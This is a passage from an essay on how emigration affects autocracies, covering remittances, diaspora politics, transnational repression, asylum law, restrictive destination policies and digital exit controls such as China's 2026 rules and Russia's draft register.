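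The two arguments can both be right about the same country. Suppose a party has 1,000 to spend, and 100 families will each turn out for it in return for 10. Remittances let the government raise that budget to 1,200, but they also make the families better off, so each now wants 15. The party can pay only 80 families and loses 20 supporters despite its larger budget. If it relied instead on twenty generals whose demands did not rise with remittances, the extra money would strengthen it. *Remittances and democratization* (2015), by the same three researchers, reports evidence that fits this, and argues that remittances should do most harm to autocracies whose ruling parties survive by handing out benefits widely. The studies also measure different outcomes. Ahmed asked whether governments fell, and a country can have more protests without its government falling.

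Dionne's *Another Resource Curse*, which uses answers from 27,713 people in 20 African countries, finds that those who received remittances were less likely to vote but more likely to contact officials and join demonstrations. Both changes can hurt a ruling party that depends on getting its clients to vote. The political scientist Jesse Acevedo finds that remittances also raise the risk that elected presidents in Latin America will lose office early, and that recipients are more tolerant of military coups. Remittances may therefore weaken an incumbent without producing a more democratic successor.

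Governments can also take some of the money emigrants send home. From 1993, Cuba let its citizens hold dollars and sold them imported goods at high prices in state shops, so much of what Cubans in Miami sent their families ended up with the government they had fled.

### Does it matter where emigrants go?

Emigrants who have lived under a freer government may change what people at home expect of their own. In 2009 the economist Antonio Spilimbergo tested this on foreign students, using records that go back to the 1950s. He found that countries became more democratic after sending students abroad, but only if the students had gone to democracies. There are exceptions, such as North Korea, whose leader Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland. Spilimbergo compared each country with itself over time, which rules out the influence of permanent traits, such as its religion or colonial past, but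 not of changes in policy. A dictatorship that was already turning towards the West might send its students there and hold elections later for the same reason. He also could not identify how the students influenced their home countries.

Moldova is a closer comparison, because its emigrants left at about the same time for two very different places. Few Moldovans had lived abroad before a financial crisis in Russia ruined their economy in 1998. By 2008 about half a million of 3.6 million were abroad, some in Russia and others in Italy and other western European countries. Toman Barsbai, Hillel Rapoport and colleagues (2017) compared later votes in communities whose emigrants had gone west with votes in communities whose emigrants had gone east, and found that westward emigration reduced support for the ruling Communist Party. *Emigration and democracy* (Docquier, Lodigiani and colleagues,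 2011) describes early evidence of the same pattern among households with no migrants, which suggests that the emigrants' views spread to neighbours.

The Communists won 60 of 101 seats in April 2009, one short of the 61 needed to elect the president. They won 48 in a repeat election that July and lost power, so even a modest shift in votes mattered. The comparison is weaker because people choose where to go, and a village that already leaned towards Europe may have sent more of its people there. Barsbai and colleagues allowed for earlier votes and ethnic differences, but they could not rule out a change of mood after 1998 that affected both where people went and how the village voted.

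Emigrants' influence at home may depend on more than whether they moved to a democracy. In Cape Verde, itself a democracy, the economists Catia Batista and Pedro Vicente surveyed people about corruption and gave them a stamped postcard to send if they wanted the results published. More people sent it in places with many emigrants, and still more where emigrants had come back. Emigrants to the United States accounted for this effect, while those who went to Portugal, also a democracy, had no effect.

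Docquier and colleagues looked for a general pattern across developing countries. Their equation, in simplified form, is:

Democracy<sub>*t*</sub> = *a* × Democracy<sub>*t*−5</sub> + *b* × Emigration<sub>*t*−5</sub> + *g* × Education<sub>*t*−5</sub> + other influences

Here *t* is the year, so each country's score depends on conditions five years earlier. A fraction *a* of any change carries over to the next five years, so a small effect accumulates. For example, if *a* is 0.6 and higher emigration adds 0.02 to the score in the first five years, the total increase is 0.032 after ten years and eventually 0.02/(1 − 0.6), or 0.05.

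Docquier and colleagues found that emigration and education at home were both associated with more democracy. The departure of unskilled workers is therefore associated with more democracy, while the departure of graduates has an uncertain effect because it raises emigration but lowers education at home. When the researchers allowed for people studying more in the hope of emigrating, as Fijians did after the coups of 1987, many countries gained in the long run but only a few in the short run. In the version they published in 2016, the effect came entirely from emigration to rich and highly democratic countries.

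Miller and Peters used geography to separate the effects of emigration from its causes. Docquier and colleagues decided against this because a country's location and size may also affect its institutions directly. They used past values of emigration and democracy instead. This method works only if the past affects today's politics in no other way. A slow economic collapse could violate that assumption by sending people abroad in one decade and bringing down the government in the next.

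In *Emigration and Political Contestation*, Peters and Miller also found that the effect of emigration depends on where people go. Although emigration generally reduces unrest, larger flows to democracies can increase non-violent protest in autocracies. Peters and Miller think emigrants pass on democratic norms and methods of peaceful opposition to people at home. Migrants to another autocracy, such as Tajik workers in Moscow, have less opportunity to learn either.

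### Exiles who organise

Besides influencing their relatives, some emigrants run newspapers and broadcasts that censors at home can't close, lobby foreign governments, raise money for parties and vote from abroad. During the Belarusian protests of 2020, the editors of Nexta, a channel on the messaging service Telegram, told marchers from Warsaw when and where to gather. The channel had about two million subscribers from a country of nine million people. President Lukashenko still stayed in power, with the help of a loyal police force and Russian support.

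Croats abroad helped to end communist rule in Croatia. Docquier and colleagues describe how emigrants in the United States and western Europe gave large sums to Franjo Tudjman's nationalist party, which beat the communists in Croatia's first free election in 1990. The emigrants then petitioned and demonstrated for Western governments to recognise Croatia's independence from Yugoslavia. But their money was useful in 1990 because the communists had already agreed to a free election. Tudjman's government later reserved 12 seats in parliament for Croats abroad, and his party won all 12 in 1995, largely on the votes of Croats in neighbouring Bosnia. Tudjman governed in an increasingly authoritarian way until he died in 1999.

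Cuban exiles were at least as good at lobbying. Miami businessmen founded the Cuban American National Foundation in 1981, and it helped maintain the American trade embargo for decades. In 1996 Congress wrote the embargo into law, so a president could not end it alone. But Fidel Castro's party was still in power when he died in 2016, at 90.

The 1996 embargo law gave Castro very little reason to concede. Under the Jackson–Vanik amendment, a government could regain trade by letting people emigrate, but the embargo law required a new government that included neither Fidel Castro nor his brother Raúl. For them, *C* was the loss of power, which no amount of trade could make up for. Cuba also had no legal opposition party for the exiles to fund. Docquier and colleagues consider it unclear whether the embargo strengthened hardliners or moderates within the regime. They add that more recent emigrants,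 who left mainly for economic reasons, tend to favour dialogue, as do the exiles' children.

Votes from abroad can decide an election if the count is honest. In November 2024 Moldova's pro-European president, Maia Sandu, narrowly lost among voters inside the country but won re-election on emigrants' votes. But emigrants don't always oppose strong rulers. In 2023 about two-thirds of the Turkish citizens who voted in Germany chose Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who had already led Turkey for twenty years.

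### How regimes reach people abroad

In May 2021 Belarusian air traffic controllers falsely told the crew of a Ryanair flight from Athens to Vilnius that there was a bomb on board, and a fighter jet escorted the plane to Minsk. Police there arrested a passenger, Roman Protasevich, who had been an editor of Nexta. This was transnational repression, in which a state uses surveillance, threats or violence against its emigrants.

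For Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan's *Collaboration and Resistance* (2026) counts 126 physical incidents of transnational repression in 2025 and 1,375 since 2014, involving at least 54 governments since 2014. Thirty governments were active in 2025, with China, Vietnam and Russia responsible for the most incidents (Freedom House, *Authoritarian Collaboration Fueled Transnational Repression in 2025*), up from 23 governments in 2024 (Freedom House, *Mass Incidents Mark Dramatic Year of Transnational Repression*, 2025). The totals leave out hacking and threatening telephone calls, which are much more common than kidnapping and harder to count.

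Most of the 126 incidents in 2025 needed the help of the country where the victim was living, since 97 were detentions or unlawful deportations. In February 2025, Thailand sent 40 Uyghur men back to China, although other countries had offered to take them. A Thai minister said this avoided Chinese retaliation. In May, Kenya's foreign minister admitted that Kenyan police had helped Ugandan agents seize Kizza Besigye, a Ugandan opposition leader who had come to Nairobi for a book launch. Democracies rarely help foreign agents like this, but they do deport people. The United States sent two Russians, a dissident and an army deserter, back to Russia, where the authorities promptly arrested both.

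A government can also pursue emigrants through Interpol, the organisation through which national police forces share information. A red notice is a request to police everywhere to find and provisionally arrest a wanted person. Interpol has a staff of 45 to check more than 10,000 requests for notices a year, about 220 each, and it generally presumes that a member state's accusations are reasonable. According to leaked documents that Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan cite, it approved 90 per cent of Russia's requests even after it introduced extra checks in response to the invasion of Ukraine. About half of the people who complained about a Russian request had it removed, but an innocent person may spend months fighting extradition first. Two Salvadoran human rights lawyers in Spain faced extradition proceedings because of Interpol notices. Interpol later withdrew the notices as political, and Spain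 granted both lawyers asylum in 2026.

Threatening emigrants' relatives is easier and doesn't require help from foreign police. In 2025 Hong Kong's authorities charged the father of Anna Kwok, a democracy campaigner in Washington, with handling her finances. They also cancelled the passports of a dozen activists abroad that year. Lukashenko has stopped Belarusian embassies from renewing passports, which puts similar pressure even on emigrants who have never joined a protest.

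Digital tools let officials watch many more emigrants than informers could. In 2025 Citizen Lab, a research group in Toronto, found that hackers had sent leaders of the World Uyghur Congress a working Uyghur-language text editor with hidden spyware. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that it had banned accounts whose users were developing a tool to monitor social media for protests against China in Western countries. A year later it described a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who had used ChatGPT to keep records of a campaign against dissidents abroad. According to the user, operators had posed as American immigration officials to frighten one dissident. With AI, one official can search and translate what thousands of emigrants write, though someone still has to decide which emigrants' parents to visit.

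### When does emigrants' influence outweigh their absence?

Suppose 400 of a town's 1,000 adults support the ruling party, and 100 people emigrate, 80 of them opponents. The party now has 380 supporters among the 900 who remain, so its share rises from 40 to about 42 per cent. The emigrants can reverse this by persuading 20 supporters at home to change sides, one for every five people who left. That seems achievable for people who telephone every week and pay for the family's medicine. Emigrants may therefore make up for the loss of democrats at home where the government can be voted out, as Moldova's Communists were.

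An entrenched regime can survive a change of opinion much more easily if nobody organises its opponents. If a town has only five people who know how to organise a strike and four of them leave, twenty new sympathisers may not replace them. Emigrants can send money and instructions, as Nexta's editors did, but they can't confront the police in person. Their help matters most when a movement already exists at home and the ruler can't rely on his forces. Belarus had a movement, but the police stayed loyal.

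The ruler also has some control over this influence, because most of it depends on family ties. Emigrants with the most influence at home usually have parents there, whom the police can threaten. An emigrant who brings her parents out can speak freely, but fewer people at home then depend on her money or listen to her.

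## Where can people go if other countries will not admit them?

Emigrants can send money home or campaign against their old government only if another country has let them in. East Germans could go to West Germany, and Soviet Jews could go to Israel. Most people who want to leave a dictatorship have no country like that to go to, and no law gives them a general right to enter another country.

### What the law promises

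Article 13(2) of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own, and to return to their own country. The *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), which, unlike the declaration, is a treaty, makes the right to leave binding on states that join it (Article 12). A state may restrict this right only by law, and only where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights and freedoms of others. The restriction must also respect the other rights in the Covenant.

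A dictator could justify almost any exit ban as "national security", but the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, reads the exceptions much more narrowly. Its *General Comment No. 27* (1999) requires a restriction to be proportionate and the least intrusive one that would work, and does not allow a state to keep someone in merely because she knows state secrets. The committee also criticised states for demanding statements from employers or relatives, requiring an invitation from abroad, and getting applicants sacked. Soviet refuseniks had faced all of these. The Soviet Union had ratified the Covenant in 1973, and North Korea joined it in 1981, so a government can accept the right on paper and still keep its border shut.

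International law protects the right to enter a country much more weakly than the right to leave one. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives people a right to enter only their "own country", which the UN Human Rights Committee extends to some non-nationals with very close ties to a country. Article 14 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to seek and enjoy asylum from persecution. An earlier draft included a right to receive asylum, but governments removed it.

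The 1951 Refugee Convention comes closest to a right of admission. Article 33 forbids states to return a refugee to a place where she would face a threat to her life or freedom because of her race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. It makes exceptions for refugees who endanger the host country's security, or who have been convicted of a particularly serious crime and endanger its people. The convention defines a refugee as someone outside her own country who has a well-founded fear of persecution on one of those five grounds, which excludes dissidents still in their own country and emigrants fleeing only poverty or corrupt officials.

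The convention does not oblige any state to issue a visa or grant asylum. But a government that cannot send refugees home, and finds no other safe country for them, has little choice but to let them stay. Governments therefore have a strong reason to stop refugees from arriving.

### Does a right to leave imply a right to enter?

Some philosophers think it is incoherent to recognise a right to leave and no right to enter. Phillip Cole made this case in *Philosophies of Exclusion* (2000). In outline, the argument runs:

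1. Everyone has a right to leave her country.
2. Nobody can leave one country without entering another, because states control practically all habitable land.
3. People do not really have a right if others may block every way of using it.
4. States therefore have a duty, at least between them, not to shut a person out everywhere.

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), Michael Walzer argued that states must let people leave but may generally refuse to let them in. He compared states to clubs, which can turn down applicants but cannot stop members from resigning. In his view, a state that locks people in forces them to belong to it, while one that keeps strangers out protects its citizens' ability to decide what sort of community they live in. But he thought states owe something to strangers in desperate need, especially refugees.

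David Miller, another political philosopher, compared the right to leave with the right to marry. The state may not forbid Anna to marry, but nobody in particular has to marry her, and if everyone she asks turns her down, they have not violated her right. In the same way, Miller argued, the right to leave binds only the state she lives in. He accepted that the right to leave would be worthless if no state ever admitted foreigners, but thought it enough that most people could expect an offer of admission from at least one.

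One reply is that people who turn Anna down make separate decisions about their own lives, whereas states jointly control every place she could go and use force to keep her out. States also tend to refuse the same people. If fifty states each admitted 2 per cent of applicants and chose independently, someone who applied to all of them would have about a 64 per cent chance of at least one offer. If all fifty chose the same 2 per cent, everyone else would have no chance. Real states fall between these two cases, but most prefer applicants with money, degrees or relatives in the country.

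This reply seems right as an objection to a world in which many people get no offer of admission, but it supports only a duty shared among states. Each state can agree that some state should admit Anna but say that it should be a different one. Lea Ypi has pointed out a further danger in insisting on treating entry and exit alike. If states may restrict entry to benefit their citizens, consistency might also permit them to restrict exit when emigration harms the people who stay. A regime that is losing its doctors could use that argument to justify stopping them from leaving.

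### How governments stop people from arriving

The simplest way for a country to keep people out is to require a visa. Hardly any country issues visas for claiming asylum, and consuls usually refuse tourist visas to applicants they suspect of planning to stay.

Governments get airlines to enforce this by fining them for each passenger who arrives without the right papers. If an airline makes 20 euros on a ticket and the fine is 3,000, it loses money on average by boarding anyone whose papers have more than about a 0.7 per cent chance of being wrong. The check-in clerk doesn't have to consider whether a passenger who is turned away will go to prison. The Human Rights Committee asked states to report on such penalties where they affect the right to leave another country.

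At sea, governments can turn boats back before they reach land. After soldiers overthrew Haiti's elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, in September 1991, the US Coast Guard picked up more than 34,000 Haitians in about six months. At first officials interviewed them and brought those with plausible asylum claims to the United States. In May 1992 President George H. W. Bush ordered the Coast Guard to take everyone straight back to Haiti. The US Supreme Court upheld this order by eight votes to one in 1993, ruling that Article 33 of the Refugee Convention did not apply on the high seas. The European Court of Human Rights took nearly the opposite view in 2012, when it ruled that Italy had violated the European Convention on Human Rights by returning people to Libya.

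European governments then relied more on other countries to stop the boats. In 2016 the European Union promised up to six billion euros for refugees in Turkey, and Turkey agreed to prevent crossings and take back people who reached the Greek islands. Arrivals in Greece by sea fell from more than 850,000 in 2015 to about 30,000 in 2017, though border closures further north also discouraged people from setting out. A transit state that stops people from leaving is enforcing exit controls for the countries they hope to reach. The Covenant protects the right to leave *any* country, so it applies to Syrians trying to leave Turkey as well as to Turkish citizens.

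Some governments intercept asylum seekers and send them elsewhere. From July 2013, Australia sent asylum seekers who arrived by boat to Nauru or Papua New Guinea and said none of them would ever settle in Australia, even if officials found them to be refugees.

### Who could get in by late 2026?

UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, counted 117.8 million forcibly displaced people at the end of 2025, down from 123.2 million a year earlier (*10 things to know about the Global Trends*, 2026). Most had not left their own countries. UNHCR put the number of refugees at 41.6 million (*Global Trends*, 2026).

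About two-thirds of refugees live in a country next to their own, and 70 per cent have been in exile for at least five years. More people therefore manage to leave than the small number of places in rich countries suggests, and their rulers still lose them as workers and taxpayers. But someone deciding whether to go has to consider that she may spend twenty years in a camp.

Resettlement, in which a government selects people abroad and brings them in, reaches very few refugees. In 2025 Canada took in 38,771, Australia 18,804 and the United States 11,513, according to Pew Research Center's *Refugee admissions to the U.S. are dropping sharply in Trump’s second term* (2026). These three have long been among the leading resettlement countries, and together they took in about one in every 600 of the world's refugees.

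The American president sets a ceiling on refugee admissions for each fiscal year, which starts in October. Pew Research Center's figures show how far it has moved:

| Fiscal year | Ceiling | Admitted | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 85,000 | 84,994 | 16,370 from the Democratic Republic of the Congo |
| 2020 | 18,000 | 11,814 | 2,868 from the Democratic Republic of the Congo |
| 2024 | 125,000 | 100,034 | 19,923 from the Democratic Republic of the Congo |
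| 2025 | 125,000 | 38,102 | 6,758 from Afghanistan |
| 2026, first ten months | 17,500 | 10,258 | 10,255 from South Africa |

The other three people in 2026 were Afghans. President Donald Trump originally set that year's ceiling at 7,500 (Federal Register, *Presidential Determination on Refugee Admissions for Fiscal Year 2026*, 2025). In May he raised it to 17,500 to admit more Afrikaners, a white minority whom he describes as victims of racial discrimination. South Africa's government rejects that description. Khaama Press' *Trump Sets US Refugee Cap at 17,500, Prioritizing White South Africans* reports that he kept the same ceiling for 2027, again mainly for Afrikaners. South Africans can vote their governments out, so the programme now does almost nothing for people living under entrenched regimes.

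Cubans have lost more than any other nationality because US immigration law had favored them most. The Cuban Adjustment Act of 1966, which is still in force, gives them a route to permanent residence. But *Cubans in U.S. sour on Trump's immigration policies* (Martínez-Beltrán, 2026) explains that many who arrived under President Joe Biden received a different immigration document from the one Cubans had traditionally used, and the Trump administration holds that this disqualifies them. *Un reportero localiza en Sudán del Sur a cubanos deportados* (Infobae, 2026) puts the number of Cubans in legal uncertainty at more than 600,000. *A man fights for a new life in Cuba* (Coto, 2026) follows one of them, Liexer De La Cruz, who had become a certified electrician in Florida. At what he took for a routine hearing in January 2026, he had seconds to choose between returning to Cuba and risking deportation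 at any moment, and he chose to return.

The United States also deports people to countries other than their own, which lets it remove migrants whose governments refuse to take them. According to WLRN's *Cubans facing deportation are being sent to third countries despite legal challenges* (2026), Cubans were the largest group by May 2026, and most of them had been sent to Mexico. Infobae reports that journalists had counted 25,447 such deportations by the end of August, under agreements with 35 countries. The governments taking deportees had received $81 million directly. A few of the Cubans were sent to South Sudan. One man there, who had lived in the United States since he was two, told a reporter that he sometimes went two or three days without food.

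Venezuelans had relied on Temporary Protected Status, which lets people from countries in crisis live and work in the United States for a limited time. In November 2025 the government ended one of their two grants, which covered 252,825 people according to Forum Together's *Temporary Protected Status Fact Sheet* (2026). Uno TV's *TPS de Venezuela* (2026) reports that the last documents still valid under the other grant expired on 2 October 2026. Courts are unlikely to restore the protection, because the Supreme Court had ruled 6–3 in June that they cannot review most decisions of this kind, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court lets US end Haiti, Syria immigrant protections* (2026). Venezuelans can still apply for asylum.

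A US presidential proclamation has restricted entry for nationals of 39 countries since January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Expanded “Travel Ban” to Take Effect January 1, 2026* (2025). Iranians, Eritreans and Afghans cannot get any ordinary type of visa, and Cubans and Venezuelans cannot get several of the main types.

The European Union's Pact on Migration and Asylum has applied since June 2026. Border officials must screen people who arrive without permission, normally within seven days. Applicants from countries whose nationals win protection in 20 per cent of cases or fewer go into a border procedure that should take no more than twelve weeks, and the law treats them as not yet having entered. If 15 per cent of applicants from a dictatorship have good claims, they must prove them at the border in the same short time as the rest. Member states must help the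 countries where most people arrive, but they may pay instead of taking anyone in.

These policies have made emigration harder but have not ended it. Infobae cites an estimate that 137,600 Cubans applied for international protection in 2025, and Latin American countries have become destinations for people who would once only have passed through them.

### How closed destinations help the ruler

In Clark and colleagues' game, *E*, the value of leaving, depends partly on whether any other country will admit the citizen. If living abroad is worth 10 to her, the journey reduces her payoff by 2 whether or not it succeeds, and *p* is her chance of getting in, then *E* = 10*p* − 2. *E* is 8 if she is certain to be admitted, but −1 if her chance is one in ten, and the government can then ignore her protest however much it needs her. Her threat to leave stops being credible once *p* falls to one in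 five, even though nothing about her own government has changed.

When other countries refuse to admit a ruler's people, he also saves the money he would have spent on keeping them in. East Germany had to build a wall because West Germany would take everyone who got across. A ruler whose people have nowhere to go can leave his border open and even boast that his citizens are free to travel.

In the summer of 1992, the US Coast Guard returned Haitians it intercepted at sea to Port-au-Prince, whereas East Germans who reached West Berlin had been able to stay. The number of Haitians setting out soon fell sharply. Haiti's military junta made no concessions to keep people at home, but it might have made none anyway, because it got part of its income from smuggling and needed Haitian workers much less than East Germany needed its nurses.

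In 1994 the United States softened its policy, and Haitians began leaving by boat again. The Coast Guard picked up more than 20,000 that summer. Americans did not want to admit them, which was one reason President Bill Clinton sent troops in September. This forced the junta out and restored Aristide. The departures helped to remove Haiti's rulers, but only because they troubled a neighbour strong enough to invade, and few people who flee by sea have such a neighbour.

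Most destinations admit some people. Suppose 1,000 people want to leave, of whom 50 are engineers. The ruler would lose 4 units from each engineer's departure and 0.1 from anyone else's, so he would lose 295 if everyone left. If other countries admit only the engineers, he could still lose 200. The other 950 would lose the little leverage they had over him, because they would have nowhere to go.

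### A world with nowhere else to go

In his 2008 essay "The Totalitarian Threat", the economist Bryan Caplan considered the extreme case, a totalitarian world government whose subjects would have nowhere to flee. He argued that the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century had to choose between openness and stability. If they let in foreign goods, ideas and visitors, their people and even their leaders could see that others lived better. If they shut the world out, they fell behind richer and better-armed rivals. A world government would not face this choice, because it would have no rivals and its subjects would have no foreign example to envy. Caplan guessed there was a 5 per cent chance that such a government would arise within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand.

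He was writing partly against people who favour world government as a protection against other catastrophes. They can reasonably answer that separate states fight wars and race to build weapons, and that a nuclear war could kill more people than most tyrannies have. Rivalry between states has not always helped their subjects either, since Moscow's wars with its neighbours were a large part of why Russian peasants became serfs.

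A world government could also be a free federation whose provinces have different laws and let people move among them, as American states do. As long as the federation stayed free, people would keep much of their ability to leave a government they disliked. But if a dictator took over the central government, he could close the provincial borders or impose the same rules on every province, and no province could shelter people from him.

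Kant thought in 1795 that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. Regimes often fall through quarrels over succession or splits in the army, which can happen without any foreign country. Caplan took succession seriously, but he thought foreign examples had helped turn later communist leaders into reformers. The Soviet Union fits his view fairly well, since Gorbachev and his advisers knew how far it had fallen behind the West. But it is only one case, and nobody has observed a world state.

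People can lose the option of leaving even if there is no world government. In Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, three superstates share most of the world, and an ordinary citizen of one can't escape to another. A Cuban whom no country will admit has no more refuge in a world of nearly two hundred governments than under a single one. Other governments can still broadcast to Cuba, trade with it or put pressure on its rulers. Under a world government, there would be nobody outside to do this.

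## How far can digital systems stop people leaving?

Few rulers can count on foreign governments to turn all their people away, so many restrict departures themselves. According to V-Dem, which asks country experts to rate political institutions, 79 per cent of today's autocracies restrict foreign travel in some way, compared with 4 per cent of democracies. Most of these restrictions are partial. Michel, Miller and Peters calculate that between 30 and 45 per cent of autocracies require exit visas. Others let most people travel but stop particular groups, such as opposition politicians or men of military age.

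Sitaula (2025) used V-Dem's ratings for 1946 to 2010 to study which autocracies restrict exit in *Understanding Emigration Policy Variation in Authoritarian Regimes*. The ratings run from 0, where hardly anyone may travel and the state punishes people who try, to 4, where people may travel freely. About 9 per cent of the cases scored 0 and 19 per cent scored 4. Comparing each country with itself over time, Sitaula found that exit rules were stricter when a government relied more on repression and when one leader held more of the power. They were looser when the government used jobs and favours to win support. How much it tried to justify its rule, for example by appealing to ideology or economic success, made no clear difference.

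Repression had by far the strongest association with travel restrictions, perhaps because a government with a large police force can close a border cheaply. But experts who think a government is brutal may rate it worse on both repression and freedom to travel, which would exaggerate the link. A single score for each country also doesn't show whom a government lets leave. East Germany, for example, released preachers and kept surgeons. The data end in 2010, before most of the systems described below existed.

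### From the identity register to the border

To stop a particular person from leaving, officials have to identify her. A paper list might give only a name, and nearly 300,000 people in China are called Zhang Wei. An identity register gives each citizen a number, to which officials can attach photographs, debts and court cases. China's exit law provides for one information platform that government departments share (*中华人民共和国出境入境管理法*, university copy, BFSU, 2023).

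The easiest way to stop people leaving is to refuse them passports, because officials then don't have to stop them at the airport. In the first half of 2021, during the pandemic, China issued about 335,000 passports, 2 per cent of the number in the same months of 2019. Meduza's *Russian men of draft age could be denied passports for foreign travel* (2026) describes Russian Interior Ministry plans to let officials reject passport applications from men of draft age who have no military ID. Clerks could do this with paper files, but a linked database lets them check every applicant in seconds and cancel passports that people already hold.

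A watch list covers people who still have valid passports. Shandong High People's Court's *关于调整限制出境相关工作的补充通知* (2019), a notice to courts in one Chinese province, requires each request to add a name to include the person's identity number and supporting legal documents. An ordinary entry lasted at most three months at a time, compared with six months for unpaid tax or an unsettled civil case and a year for a terrorism suspect. Clerks using paper lists had to send each change to every crossing, whereas a shared database can update all crossings at once. Holding 100,000 names in a database costs little more than holding 1,000.

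Airlines send passengers' details to many governments before departure. In 2017 the UN Security Council required all states to develop systems for analysing such data to catch terrorists. A government can use the same systems to stop a critic from leaving. China also checks identity numbers when people buy tickets. By the end of 2018 it had blocked people on official blacklists from buying air tickets 17.5 million times, though many of those flights would have been domestic.

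Face recognition at airports makes it harder to leave on someone else's passport. A gate compares the traveller's face with the photograph stored in the passport's chip. A watch-list search compares the traveller's face with every face on the list, so it can find a wanted person travelling under a false name. AI has made face recognition much more accurate. In tests by the American standards agency NIST, the best programs miss the right person in well under 1 per cent of searches when the photographs are good.

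Someone who avoids official crossings still has to reach the border. China requires its citizens to hold permits for some border areas, and began issuing them electronically in April 2026, according to the National Immigration Administration's *Announcement on the Implementation of Electronic Border Administration Area Permit* (2026). The agency's stated aim was to make applying easier, but electronic permits can also give police a searchable record of who planned to enter these areas. Along the border, software can monitor hundreds of cameras and alert a patrol only when it detects a person, so the state needs fewer guards per kilometre.

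Face recognition and automated surveillance depend on AI. The other controls need databases that governments could have built in the 1990s, and officials to keep them up to date.

### China's exit rules of 2026

In July 2026 China's cabinet, the State Council, published new exit and entry rules, which took effect on 15 September. The state could already stop many people from leaving. Chongqing Municipal Government's *Prohibited Exit Situations* (2026) lists criminal suspects, people in unsettled civil cases and employers who owe wages. The exit law also let State Council departments bar anyone whose departure might endanger national security or interests. In March 2026 the authorities barred the chief executive of the AI company Manus from leaving during a review of its sale to Meta, according to press reports cited in CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), a Japanese analysis of the new rules.

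The new rules add more specific grounds. Article 4, in the Chinese text and translation of Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), allows these bans:

| Reason for the ban | Who decides | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Police detention for getting travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
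| Illegal activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | A State Council department or the person's provincial government | Six months to three years after returning to China |
| Breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another State Council department | No limit stated |

Article 3 requires travellers to give true and lawful reasons for their applications, and officials checking them may demand documents and electronic data. The officials can refuse permission to leave because of a false statement. Article 6 requires the authority that imposes a ban to explain it in writing and say how the person can seek redress. But the authority need not tell the person anything if doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. The person may then learn of the ban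 only at the airport, and will find it hard to appeal without knowing the grounds.

Song and Guan (2026), in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, a commentary by two lawyers, stress that the rules do not generally require people to get permission to leave, and that officials may not ban someone solely because of her job or employer. China's internet regulator also told the public that ordinary travellers had nothing to fear, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). But Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, points out in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that officials can define security offences vaguely, and that outsiders will learn how they use the power to stop people leaving only from actual cases.

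Chong's concern seems justified for engineers. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether even a conversation or remote access to a computer could count as transferring controlled technology abroad, so an engineer may find it hard to be sure she has broken no rule. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) describes separate restrictions that require some leading AI staff to get approval before travelling.

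Such bans do a ruler little harm. East Germany had to confine nearly everyone to keep its doctors, which hurt its finances and reputation. China can stop a few thousand engineers from leaving while its other citizens holiday abroad, so *D* is far lower.

### How have governments used these systems?

In late 2016, police across Xinjiang, the region in western China where most Uyghurs live, ordered residents to hand in their passports and ask for them back if they wanted to travel. Human Rights Watch reported at the time that one prefecture also demanded DNA samples and voice recordings from people applying for travel documents. The recall needed little technology beyond a list of passport holders, but it kept people from leaving when the government began detaining Uyghurs in enormous numbers the following year. Leaked records from one county list applying for a passport as a reason for detention.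 The Stasi had also used such applications to find opponents, but it often let the applicants leave the country eventually.

Saudi Arabia's Absher app let a woman's male guardian, usually her father or husband, decide from his phone whether she could travel abroad and for how long. Officials therefore did not have to judge each case. The guardian could also get a text message when she used her passport. But the app could check only that someone had access to his account. In 2019 two sisters, Maha and Wafa al-Subaie, took their father's phone, gave themselves permission and flew to Georgia. That August, after criticism from abroad and several widely reported escapes, the government let women over 21 get passports and travel without a guardian's consent.

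In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province in central China, misused the pandemic health codes on people's phones. A code turned red if its holder might have Covid-19, and a red code kept the holder off trains and out of public buildings. The officials gave red codes to 1,317 customers of rural banks that had frozen their savings. Some had come to the city to protest, while others were elsewhere and had only scanned a Zhengzhou code that someone had sent them. The case concerned travel within China, but it shows how easily officials can turn an existing control against new people. It also shows a limit to such misuse, because the scheme caused a public outcry and the authorities punished five officials. On 10 July more than a thousand depositors still demonstrated in Zhengzhou, and the authorities soon began to repay smaller savers.

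Russia's electronic draft register has the most direct effect on leaving. During the call-up of September 2022, officials had to deliver each summons in person, so a man could avoid it by staying away from home. Under a law of April 2023, a summons counts as delivered seven days after it appears in the register, even if the man has not seen it. Men who fail to report are automatically barred from travelling abroad, and after 20 days they face limits on driving, borrowing and selling property (The Moscow Times, *Belarus Closes Transit Route for Russian Military Conscripts*, 2026).

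UNN's *In Russia, reservists have begun facing restrictions on leaving the country* (2026) gives figures from Go by the Forest, a project that helps Russians avoid military service. Of 73 conscripts who contacted it after trying to cross the border in the second half of August 2026, 23 could not leave. They are not representative of all conscripts, since those who expected or met trouble were more likely to ask for help. Even so, 50 of them got out, which suggests that the register was far from closing the border to conscripts.

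The register also helps the army find men who are barred from leaving. According to Dagens' *Putin blocks men from leaving Russia in desperate search for more soldiers*, border officials at a Moscow airport told a 28-year-old that he had to go to his draft office in person to have his ban lifted.

### Can software tell who intends to leave for good?

All these controls work better if the state knows whom to stop. It usually doesn't know which ordinary travellers plan to stay abroad. In principle, software could look for people who sell a flat, withdraw their savings, take language lessons or ask friends about jobs in Berlin. Reading private messages for such hints once took an informer or a censor, but language models can do it with much less human labour. However, no government has published evidence that it can reliably predict who will emigrate.

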